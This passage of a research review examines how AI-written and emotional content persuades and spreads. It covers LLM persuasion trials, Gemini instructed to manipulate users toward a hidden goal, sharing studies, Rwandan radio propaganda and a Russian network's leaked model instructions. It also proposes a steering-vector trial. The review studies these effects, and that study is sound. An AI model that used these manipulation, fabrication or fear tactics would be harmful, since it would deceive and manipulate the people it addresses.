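The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Across the experiments, more false claims did not go with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. One large Llama model was no more persuasive when told to invent information than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts. That test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

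The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points. The models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A propagandist who doesn't mind spreading falsehoods can therefore make a model considerably more persuasive by asking it for more evidence, without changing the emotional tone.

### Opinions and petitions

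*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinion and action among 14,779 people in the UK. The causes included protecting trees, ending the suffering of mother pigs and letting asylum seekers work. Participants could sign a real petition, and the researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address and submitted the form. The control group talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

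Conversations that promoted the petition raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used newer models, but also different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that the models had become more persuasive.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, and all of them worked:

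| Strategy | Increase in signing, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Combine any of the strategies | 23.7 |
| Make a concrete plan to sign | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Arouse empathy and moral outrage | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Encourage people to see themselves as someone who acts | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Have people imagine regretting inaction | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
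| Show that individual actions make a difference | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The four strategies in the middle probably averaged about 19 points, since the groups were of similar size and the overall average was 19.7. With roughly 1,000 people per strategy, two equally good strategies could differ by about four points by chance. So although the emotional strategy worked, it was not clearly better or worse than most of the others.

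The model appealed to empathy and moral outrage, not fear or disgust, by using vivid imagery, asking people to take someone else's perspective, and presenting the problem as an injustice. Empathy draws people towards someone who is suffering, and outrage makes them want to right a wrong, whereas fear and disgust mostly make people keep away. The result shows that an emotional conversation can lead to action, but one that used fear or disgust could work better or worse.

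The experiment also provides some evidence about felt emotion, which the reader studies lack. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had experienced the feelings or thoughts that each strategy was meant to produce. Each strategy generally scored highest on its own target. An instruction to a model can therefore affect what people say they feel, at least with empathy and outrage in a live conversation.

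Changing opinions and getting signatures seemed to require different approaches. Presenting facts was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it. Opinion changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who did.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on opinion and its effect on signing (0.18). With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the two effects may still be related. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and conversation type was 0.05, which is also very uncertain. The results for facts are better evidence that effects on opinion can be poor predictors of effects on action.

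Frightening text might therefore move sympathisers to act even if it changed few minds. That would fit the earlier finding that fear appeals work better when they recommend a one-time action, but nobody tested it here. The participants were also paid to spend several minutes with a chatbot, and signing a petition takes little effort. Both make it easier to get people to act than it would be with a stranger's post about something more demanding.

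### Manipulation and appeals to fear

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closer to testing fear. In the conversations they call "steered", they gave the model instructions in a system prompt, which it processes before the user's first message. They did not add vectors to the model's activations.

The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who considered public policies, investments or food supplements. One group talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to pursue a hidden goal using specified manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind (2026) describes this set-up as simulated misuse. For a second group, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was not supposed to deceive anyone or invent information. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

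Another model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Appeals to fear were among the three most common tactics, along with appeals to guilt and "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group or blaming it unfairly. Because the percentages cover all eight tactics, they are only upper limits on the share of replies that appealed to fear.

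The definition of a fear appeal covered only exaggerated or invented dangers, so an accurate warning would not count even if it was frightening. Disgust was not on the list. Maligning an out-group is related to disgust in propaganda, but a speaker can call people lazy or dishonest without making anyone feel revulsion.

The next table gives the results for public policy, calculated from the study's participant counts:

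| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or already on that side, and became much more convinced | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| On the other side at first, and switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up some of their bonus for the cause | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The share of replies with a manipulative tactic more than tripled when the AI was told to manipulate, yet none of the outcomes differed reliably between the two AI groups. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, which makes this useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out an added effect from manipulation. Among people who started on the other side, the instruction could plausibly have lowered the rate of switching by up to 2 percentage points or raised it by up to 10.

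The instruction made a difference in the other two subjects. The share of people who became much more convinced of their preferred investment rose from 42% to 49%, and for supplements it rose from 50% to 59%. The share who switched to the other supplement rose from 41% to 55%. These substantial increases are evidence against a general claim that manipulative instructions don't work.

Fear may or may not have caused these effects. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear what Gemini did differently when it discussed investments and supplements. In the supplement conversations, Gemini without the instruction to manipulate persuaded people no better than the cards did, and participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution about health made it stick closely to its script. The manipulative version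 may therefore have done better partly because its conversation was livelier.

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

These associations can't show that fear backfires, because the model chose its tactics as the conversation went along. It may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped. Similarly, a person who was already receptive might have given the model more chances to blame an out-group. The findings still don't support the idea that fear is especially effective, and they suggest that hostility towards a group should be tested separately.

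The results also differed between countries, most of all between India and the other two. In the policy conversations, for example, Indian participants' existing views strengthened less often, but they signed petitions more often. A test of fear in one country may therefore be a poor guide to its effect in another.

### AI compared with human persuaders

In the two experiments from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI and human text were about equally persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports similar findings. In one comparison, political messages written by GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those written by professional consultants. In another, arguments written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as human ones.

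Conversation may give AI more of an advantage, since a model can produce relevant facts almost instantly. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Schoenegger and colleagues in which models outperformed people who had a financial incentive to persuade. But in some comparisons between chatbots and people, the format differs too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on immigration in which some participants watched a human advocate speak for 30 to 60 seconds, while others could chat with an AI for more than eight minutes. If the chatbot did better in such a comparison, the extra time and the chance to ask questions could explain it.

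Groups without good writers have the most to gain from a model, because they could reach roughly professional quality at once. But ordinary AI text would give them that benefit, so it shouldn't count towards the uplift from fear or disgust. Asking for facts instead of only for persuasion added 2.3 points, so an operator would have reason to prefer fear only if it added more than that, or added to the effect of facts.

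### The missing trial

Researchers have measured the text that steering produces and, in separate studies, how unsteered text affects readers' opinions, but they have not measured how steered text affects opinions. A trial that tested this would have to measure how much emotion adds to the effect of a plain message, and how much a steering vector adds to the effect of a good prompt.

Seven groups would be enough:

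| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| 1. Control | A text on an unrelated subject |
| 2. Plain | The model's ordinary argument for a proposal |
| 3. Fear by prompt | The same argument, with a request for fear |
| 4. Fear by prompt and vector | As in group 3, with a fear vector added |
| 5. Disgust by prompt | The same argument, with a request for disgust |
| 6. Disgust by prompt and vector | As in group 5, with a disgust vector added |
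| 7. Facts | An argument with as much evidence as possible |

Comparing groups 3 and 5 with group 2 would show what the emotion adds. Comparing group 4 with group 3, and group 6 with group 5, would show what steering adds to prompting. Groups 1 and 7 would show how persuasive the plain argument is and how much an operator could gain from facts instead of emotion.

The proposals should be harmless and local, such as replacing a swimming pool's filter, and the texts should direct any disgust at objects, not people. In groups 2 to 6, the texts should have the same length and make the same factual claims. Otherwise, a frightening text might be more persuasive because it contained an extra fact, or less persuasive because it left one out. Before the trial, a separate group of readers should rate the texts so the researchers can choose the strongest steering that keeps the texts clear.

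The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in each group and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in points on the 0-to-100 scale. The term σ is how much people's final opinions vary after accounting for their starting opinions. In the third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the difference between two instructions, each tested on about 2,230 participants, had a standard error of 0.47, which implies a σ of about 15.7.

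The two *z* terms control the risk of error. Sharing the usual 5% risk of a false positive among the four main comparisons gives a $z_{\alpha}$ of 2.50. An 80% chance of detecting a real effect gives a $z_{\beta}$ of 0.84. For a difference of one point:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 15.7^2 \times (2.50+0.84)^2}{1^2} \approx 5{,}500$$

| Smallest difference to detect | People per group | People in all seven groups |
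|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 610 | 4,300 |
| 2 points | 1,375 | 9,600 |
| 1 point | 5,500 | 38,500 |

A trial of about 10,000 people, the size of the DeepMind study, would therefore be enough to find out whether fear or disgust adds roughly as much as facts did. Detecting an effect of one point would take nearly four times as many people, which is still only half the number of responses in the 2025 trials. The larger trial is preferable because the fear-appeal experiments suggest that making an already frightening message more frightening has little or no effect.

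The trial would also need many different texts. Suppose the true effects of texts in the same group have a standard deviation of two points. With 20 texts per group, this variation alone would give the difference between two groups a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is too large to detect a one-point effect however many people took part. With 500 texts per group, each read by 11 people, this standard error would fall to about 0.13 points. A model can easily write that many texts, though people would have to check a sample of them.

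Besides giving their opinion, participants should report how much fear and disgust they felt and how far they trusted the writer, and have the chance to sign a petition. If the persuasive effect halved within a month, as it did for GPT-4o's written message, detecting it at that point would take four times as many people. Some participants should see the text in an imitation social media feed, where they can scroll past it, to measure how many people a disgusting post drives away.

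## Observational studies: online spread, propaganda and violence

Observational studies record what people do with messages they come across in ordinary life, such as passing them on or acting on a call to violence. They are the best evidence on reach, the last of the five links, because in trials, researchers choose who reads each message. Morally charged posts tend to spread further, and a radio station that called for killing probably increased participation in the Rwandan genocide. But real-life messages that carry fear or disgust also contain news, accusations and sometimes orders, and these studies can rarely separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the other content.

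### Disgust in replies to false news

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets by about 3 million people on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Each chain carried a claim that fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that first posted them. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so the difference came from human users.

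The researchers then counted words associated with eight emotions in the replies. Replies to false claims expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true claims expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The abstract also lists fear among the emotions that false stories inspired, but the results section gives figures only for surprise and disgust.

The difference in disgust between false and true claims was small. False claims stood out much more for their novelty, meaning how far their topics differed from what the user had seen in the previous 60 days. Vosoughi and colleagues measured these differences with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was 0.102 for disgust, 0.205 for surprise and between 0.415 and 0.457 for novelty.

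These words also came from people reacting to the claim, so they don't measure the tone of the original post. Someone who replies "what a disgusting lie" is disgusted with whoever posted it. Such replies may have been common in this sample, because the researchers found the claims by looking for replies that linked to fact-checking sites. The study is good evidence that falsehoods spread faster on Twitter, but it can't show that disgust or fear was the cause.

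### Moral and emotional words

For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used two word lists to count moral words, emotional words and words that were both, such as "hate". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change. Words that were only moral or only emotional had weaker and less consistent associations with retweets.

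Sadness was associated with fewer retweets on all three subjects. Anger was associated with more retweets of posts about climate change and fewer of posts about same-sex marriage, where most of the conversation was cheerful. Disgust had no significant effect, and the researchers did not test fear. So the best-known result on emotion and sharing does not directly support the idea that posts expressing fear or disgust spread further.

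Even the general result proved fragile at first. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced it in the original data, then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. For comparison, they tested an absurd theory that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The table shows the change in sharing associated with each extra word or letter, before adjusting for factors such as follower count.

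| Subject of the tweets | Each moral-emotional word | Each X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +15% | +8% |
| The Mueller report | +28% | +12% |
| The #MeToo movement | no increase | +13% |
| US election of 2016 | no increase | +1% |
| The Women's March | no increase | no increase |
| The Brexit referendum result | no increase | no increase |

Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of the six sets, and the three letters did so in four. When Burton and colleagues compared the two simple models directly, the letters predicted sharing better in five sets. After the usual adjustments, the association with moral-emotional words also disappeared for COVID-19. The letters are not a plausible reason for people to share a tweet. But with hundreds of thousands of tweets, almost any feature will correlate with sharing for some reason, and a small *p*-value can't show whether that reason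 is interesting.

A larger analysis has since restored part of the original finding. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study on 849,266 messages with a preregistered plan and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. It also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated a 12% increase, with a confidence interval from 6% to 19%. This addresses the concern that the association was a fluke of three datasets, but not Burton and colleagues' other objection, that a correlation can't show what would happen if someone deliberately added the words to a post.

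The effect also varies widely around the average, depending on the topic. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals, but its effect on sharing was weaker or even reversed when the topic was how institutions governed. In debates that mixed the two kinds of blame, fear drove sharing and moral-emotional wording could backfire. This is the clearest sign in these studies that fear in particular can help a message spread, but it comes from one type of debate.

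### How much extra reach sharing could bring

Suppose that the 12% is causal and that a fear setting adds one moral-emotional word to each post. The gain in readers depends on how readily the post was already spreading. If each reader's shares bring in an average of *r* new readers, and *r* is below 1, then a post that starts with *N* readers eventually reaches

$$N + Nr + Nr^2 + \dots = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

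With 1,000 initial readers, raising *r* by 12% has these effects:

| New readers per reader (*r*) | Total readers, plain post | Total readers, with 12% more sharing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,111 | 1,126 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,273 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 9,615 | 92% |

A post that hardly anyone shares gains almost nothing, but one already close to spreading by itself nearly doubles its audience. Most posts are in the first group. In the 2017 study by Brady and colleagues, about 70% or more of the tweets on each subject were never retweeted. An operator with many accounts could still benefit if a few posts fell in the last row, but would have trouble predicting which ones.

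The new readers may also need the least persuading. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased sharing more among people who agreed with the author's politics than among opponents. On same-sex marriage, the results were too uncertain to show whether the two groups differed.

### Disgust in urban legends

The evidence for disgust is better in a less political setting. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, studied urban legends, such as the 1970s rumour that McDonald's added ground earthworms to its hamburgers. They proposed that stories compete to be retold, and that a story can win by provoking an emotion most people share, whether or not the story is true.

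Three studies tested this. In the first, people were more willing to pass on stories that disgusted them more, even after the researchers controlled for how true and useful the stories seemed. In the second, the researchers wrote more and less disgusting versions of randomly sampled legends, and people preferred to pass on the most disgusting version. In the third, the researchers counted disgusting elements, such as someone swallowing a contaminated substance, in legends from the internet. Legends with more of these elements appeared on more websites.

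The second study is an experiment. It is the closest of the three to what an operator would do, because it compares weaker and stronger versions of the same story. It also complicates the earlier concern that disgust makes people look away, since people may recoil from a story about a rat in a takeaway and still want to tell their friends about it.

Later research suggests that the effect varies by culture and isn't limited to disgust. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information* (2016) found that Americans, but not Indians, preferred to pass on stories with rats and maggots. Indian participants were more interested than Americans in passing on happy surprises and good news, such as the opening of a public facility. Stubbersfield had 120 people read legends and retell them from memory in chains of three, with each person's version passed to the next.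 Highly emotional legends were retold more accurately than mild ones, but it made no difference whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Amusement and interest also helped.

An urban legend is also entertainment. People enjoy repeating the earthworm story because it is revolting and they don't have to do anything about it. Someone who shares a post describing a neighbour or a minority as filthy takes a side in public, so the results for legends may not apply to such posts.

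### Why sharing isn't belief

Moral outrage is closer to politics. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, define it as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They analysed more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, classifying the links by whether the news source was trustworthy. Responses to tweets linking to untrustworthy sources were more likely to contain outrage, with an average odds ratio of 1.86. If 20% of responses to trustworthy news contained outrage, for example, about 32% of responses to untrustworthy news would.

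Posts that provoked outrage also spread more, whichever kind of source they linked to. The spread could in turn have increased the outrage, because a widely shared post reaches more people who might be outraged by it. To test whether outrage increases sharing, the researchers showed 730 Americans 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false, half of them chosen to provoke high outrage. People were more willing to share the high-outrage headlines, and about equally willing to share true and false ones.

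A second group of 745 people rated how accurate the headlines were. They could tell true from false to some extent, and outrage did not significantly change this, although it did make people more willing to share headlines. The accuracy result is less certain than the sharing result, because outrage could have made people considerably better or worse at telling true from false without the experiment detecting it. The estimated effect was 0.15, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.68, while the overall difference between ratings of true and false headlines was only 0.65.

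People share things for many reasons unrelated to believing them. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that sharing can show loyalty to a political group or announce a moral position, and that someone caught sharing a falsehood can say they only meant that it would be outrageous if true. On Facebook, links with more angry reactions also had more shares from people who had not opened them, and who can hardly have been persuaded by the articles' contents. The pattern was similar for the other emotional reactions, so sharing without reading isn't specific to outrage.

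Retweets therefore measure reach. They don't show how many readers changed their minds, and some people share a post to mock or condemn it. A widely shared story can still be widely believed. Heath and colleagues describe the American fear that strangers put razor blades in Halloween sweets. In a 1985 poll, 60% of parents worried that their children might become victims, although a researcher who checked every reported incident since 1958 found a few minor cuts and many hoaxes. National magazines had also printed the warnings, so word of mouth was not parents' only source.

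The outrage studies have two limits as evidence about fear and disgust. Facebook has an "angry" button but no disgusted one, so the Facebook results can't separate the anger in outrage from the disgust. The experiment compared different headlines rather than milder and stronger wordings of the same headline. A more outrageous headline usually reports a more outrageous event, whereas an operator who turns up fear or disgust has to work with whatever event is at hand.

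### How hills isolate the effect of a radio station

The strongest evidence that propaganda can change behaviour comes from radio. Its effect is usually hard to measure because people choose what to listen to, and those who choose a hateful station may already be hateful. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing places where signal strength differs because of accidents of geography.

Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) used Rwanda's hills in this way to study Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which broadcast propaganda against the Tutsi minority before the genocide of 1994 and called for the extermination of Tutsis during it. The station had one transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weaker one in the capital. A hilltop could block the signal to one village but not to the next. Yanagizawa-Drott predicted reception across the country in 90-metre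 squares, with software that radio engineers use to plan broadcasts.

He measured participation in the violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages. The main calculation was:

$$\log(h) = \beta r + \text{controls} + \gamma + \varepsilon$$

Here *h* is the number of people prosecuted in a village, *r* is the share of the village with reception, γ is a separate baseline for each commune (a group of villages), and ε is unexplained variation. The controls include distance from the transmitter and the village's altitude, since the station's founders may have placed the transmitters near likely supporters. The baseline limits the comparison to villages in the same commune. The remaining variation in reception depends mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal.

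An increase in reception of one standard deviation, or about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12–13% more participation. That implies a β of about 0.5, since $e^{0.5 \times 0.23} \approx 1.12$. By the same formula, a village with complete reception would have about 65% more participants than one with none, though only a tenth of the villages had reception over at least half their area. Reception of another station that did not call for genocide had no effect, so radio reception in general doesn't explain the result.

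In total, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10% of those prosecuted. The station's estimated share was much larger among militia members than among other participants:

| Kind of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Other individuals | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |

Of the 22,000 militia members, about 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages received the broadcasts, and only 6,000 because their own village did. Interviews with perpetrators fit this pattern, suggesting that the broadcasts persuaded a few influential people, who then recruited others face to face.

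### Objections to the Rwandan estimate

Danning (2018) argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that reception is a poor measure of listening. People in that part of Africa often carried radios to the fields or listened together in bars and markets. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to a radio, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Census data also support this, since 34% of households owned a radio but only about 20% of the population had reception according to the model.

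This objection is fair, but it doesn't clearly mean the estimate is too high. If people in villages with poor predicted reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than predicted, and comparing them would tend to understate the station's effect. The estimate would be too high only if the errors followed some pattern, for example if hilly villages had both worse predicted reception and less violence for another reason. Danning raises this possibility, noting that terrain may have affected where people built their homes, but does not show that it happened.

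He also tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages not used to fit the model. Given two random villages, the full model correctly identified the one with more participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% without the reception data. Danning takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the measure. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because an effect of 12% can be real and still rarely change which of two very different villages had more violence.

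A third objection is that Nyseth Brehm's commune-level analysis found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. But Nyseth Brehm and Yanagizawa-Drott addressed different questions. Yanagizawa-Drott deliberately set aside differences between communes, which account for 72% of the variation in reception, because the transmitters' locations could have distorted them. Nyseth Brehm's earlier work did find that violence started sooner in communes with more coverage.

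Danning himself accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect, especially where announcers named people and said where to find them. Overall, RTLM probably increased participation, but the figure of 10% is much less certain.

### Nazi Germany and other broadcasts

Adena and colleagues used a similar method for Germany in the 1930s but, as Danning describes, they could also check predicted signal strength against local radio subscriptions, which made it more certain that better reception meant more listening. They found that radio exposure affected both votes for the Nazi party and antisemitic acts, and that the effect depended on local history. Nazi broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews to the authorities and more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* in places where antisemitism had long been common, but had the opposite effect where it had been rare.

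So the same words, presumably with the same emotion, moved one audience towards the speaker and another away. A national average would have hidden both effects. The experiments on climate claims found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, with the strongest reactions among people who already held extreme views.

The other broadcasting studies in Danning's survey have equally mixed results. Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties. In East Germany, Crabtree and colleagues found no link between West German television and protests against the government. Broadcasts evidently can change political behaviour, but their effect depends on the audience and what else is going on.

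### What the Rwandan broadcasts contained

Reception exposed a village to everything RTLM broadcast, which included popular music and gossip as well as propaganda. The study therefore estimates the effect of the whole station. The propaganda had at least four elements that could have led people to take part:

- **Fear.** The station claimed that Tutsi rebels were committing atrocities and planning to take power, and presented killing as self-defence.
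- **Contempt and disgust.** Announcers often called Tutsis cockroaches.
- **Permission and orders.** Listeners learnt that the government encouraged the killing and would not punish it, and that they could take the victims' property.
- **Threats.** Hutus who refused to take part risked being treated as accomplices of the enemy, and militias and soldiers killed thousands who opposed the campaign.

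The last two could have changed behaviour without any emotional language, because even a calm announcement that the state will not prosecute murder, and may kill those who refuse to help, gives people powerful reasons to act. Some perpetrators who spoke to the journalist Jean Hatzfeld talked mostly about loot, such as cattle and metal roofing sheets. Yanagizawa-Drott treats both emotional appeals and this information as possible causes, but his design cannot separate their effects.

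Fear caused by the station's stories is also difficult to separate from fear of real threats. A listener might have feared Tutsi rebels because of the stories, which is the kind of fear an amplified text produces, but might instead have feared the local militia because its threats were real.

RTLM had advantages that few online propagandists have. Many Rwandans could not read, newspapers rarely reached the countryside, and most people got their news only from radio. Listeners trusted RTLM more than the government's older station, which played classical music on the morning after the president's assassination while RTLM reported the news. The effect also seems to have been larger in villages with less education. This agrees with Guriev and Treisman's theory, described by Huang and Chen, that propaganda is most effective when people have no other source of information. Huang and Chen also describe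 a model by Gehlbach and Sonin in which too much bias is counterproductive because the audience stops paying attention. An anonymous account that posts frightening content has neither a government's authority nor a captive audience, so the Rwandan figures are a poor guide to what it could achieve.

### Whether dehumanising language causes violence

People who go on to organise mass killing often describe their victims as vermin. It is unclear whether this language helps cause the killing or only accompanies it, because people who plan a massacre have a strong motive to talk this way.

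According to court records that Danning summarises, RTLM used "cockroach" before April 1994 for the rebels and sometimes for Tutsis in general. After the president's death, it used the word more often, treated all Tutsis as the enemy and began to call for their extermination. But in the recordings Kimani analysed, the most common inflammatory statements were reports of rebel atrocities, claims that Tutsis were part of the war or a conspiracy, and warnings that the rebels wanted power over the Hutus. By that count, RTLM relied more on stories of danger than on disgust, though an announcer could use both in one sentence.

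People who think dehumanising language matters point out that most of us find it hard to hurt a neighbour. Calling the neighbour a cockroach may weaken that reluctance, and repeating it on the radio may convince listeners that everyone else now sees the neighbour that way. In Yanagizawa-Drott's terms, the language could make people more willing to take part in the violence even if it gave them no new information.

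The timing fits this account poorly. According to Straus, whose research Danning cites, RTLM broadcast its most extreme material after most of the killing had already happened. In the commune of Maraba, the violence began nearly two weeks after the assassination, one day after Rwanda's new president visited. Maraba had poor radio reception, so its case can't show what effect RTLM had elsewhere, but something other than the radio evidently started the violence there.

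The language and the violence also had common causes. The station's founders belonged to the movement that ran the militias, and one of them gave journalists scripts to read. When such people used harsher words, they were probably also distributing weapons. Even if "cockroach" had become common months before every massacre, the word could have helped cause the killing or only accompanied preparations for it, which also take months.

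The two explanations can both be partly right. Words might create little hatred but do much to signal that the authorities now permit violence. Danning notes that genocide doesn't require most people to take part, only that they don't resist. Dehumanising language might reduce resistance by making bystanders less willing to protect the victims, an effect that would not appear in prosecution records at all.

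Rumours during riots raise the same problem, even though no government is behind them. Heath and colleagues recount that in Detroit in 1943, white residents heard that black people had thrown a white baby from a bridge, while black residents heard that white sailors had thrown a black baby. The stories grew more terrible as people repeated them, and they gave each side reason to be frightened and angry. But these rumours spread after the fighting had begun, so they could have prolonged it but not started it.

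### Exposure beside other influences on violence

Radicalisation is the process by which someone comes to support or use violence for a political cause. Extremist material may contribute to it, since people who commit such violence have often read or watched a great deal of it. However, the link between exposure and violence exists partly because sympathisers seek the material out. It is also hard to tell how much the material contributed if friends had already persuaded someone.

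Studies that avoid the first problem tend to find effects mainly among people already inclined to agree. Chan and colleagues, cited by Danning, found that the arrival of broadband increased racist hate crimes in the United States, but only in areas with higher levels of racism. Broadband brings much more than extremist material, including new ways for people to find one another. According to Weeraratne, campaigns that blamed minorities in Indonesia led to anti-Chinese riots only where local conditions made the accusations seem relevant.

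Personal contact appears to have mattered more than broadcasts in Rwanda. Straus interviewed 210 confessed and convicted perpetrators and found that local people had recruited most of them. McDoom found that participants in one area tended to live in the same neighbourhoods and households as other participants, and concluded that peer pressure was the main influence. Nyseth Brehm found more violence in communes with weaker social ties. These researchers measured different things on different scales, so their results can't be ranked precisely. The results also don't rule out an indirect role for radio, because the people who recruited their neighbours may have been listening to it.

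This affects how to interpret a small average effect. If a frightening post leaves most readers unmoved but makes a few more committed, an opinion survey will show almost no change. In Rwanda, those few seem to have recruited others. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 16,000 additional militia members through neighbouring villages is nearly three times his estimate for direct exposure. The petition trials showed a similar pattern in a harmless setting, where signing increased mostly among people who already supported the cause. A study of amplified text would therefore need to measure what committed readers do next and whom they talk to, as well as the average reader's opinion.

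## Case reports: how propagandists use AI

Case reports describe what particular propagandists did, usually after a company or government agency caught them. Reports from 2025 and 2026 show operators using AI to write more text, rewrite real news with a political slant, and hide who was behind the campaigns. The operators told models whom to praise or condemn, and one wanted an aggressive tone, but none of the reports describes a request for fear or disgust, or mentions activation steering. Most campaigns seem to have reached few people, except where operators already had a radio station, a state news outlet or popular influencers to carry their content.

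### The leaked instructions of a Russian network

The best evidence on tone comes from CopyCop, a pro-Russian network that runs hundreds of websites posing as news outlets. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites, covering December 2024 to December 2025. It compares them with 2,385 articles on similar subjects by human journalists, from the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France.

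The propaganda scored as more negative than the journalism on three AI classifiers and on a count of positive and negative words. It also grew more negative towards the end of each article, according to the only classifier trained specifically to judge sentiment. About 11% of sentences in the propaganda contained quotations, compared with 32% in the journalism. Icard and colleagues describe the propaganda's habit of drawing catastrophic conclusions from ordinary news, which they class as a mix of exaggeration and appeal to fear. One article accused President Macron's government of ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles, "thereby exacerbating an already critical economic situation".

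The two collections differ in purpose as well as authorship, so these results don't show that AI made the articles more negative. Human propagandists might have written equally negative articles. Negativity is also much broader than fear or disgust. For example, an article that calls a president incompetent is negative but may not frighten or disgust anyone.

The operators sometimes carelessly published the model's comments along with the article, and these comments show more directly what the operators wanted. Icard and colleagues used another language model to search for such comments, and it found them in 238 articles (9% of the total) on 50 of the 84 sites. These counts are approximate because the researchers did not check them against human judgements.

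One article began with the model's account of how it had followed ten instructions. The model had to rewrite an existing article in French, leave out other media, condemn Macron, the Ukrainian president and Ukraine's military leaders, write positively about Vladimir Putin, and focus on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. None of the instructions called for fear, disgust or any other emotion. Instructions like these could easily have produced the bicycle sentence, which attacks Macron and brings in the economy.

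The full list of instructions comes from a single article, so the operators may have used others elsewhere. But the model left comments on its task in 115 articles, including a note that the original had not mentioned Macron, which suggests that similar political instructions were common. The model did not follow them very skilfully, and the article with the full list warned readers against conspiracy theories while repeating one.

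### Which model wrote the articles

CopyCop is especially relevant to steering because its operators seem to run their own models. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, concludes in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that they probably use uncensored versions of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. According to the US Treasury and The Washington Post, Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers.

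The evidence for Llama is indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, spoke publicly about an uncensored Llama model. A television interview with him showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. Recorded Future then named two likely versions, partly because they were the most popular uncensored ones.

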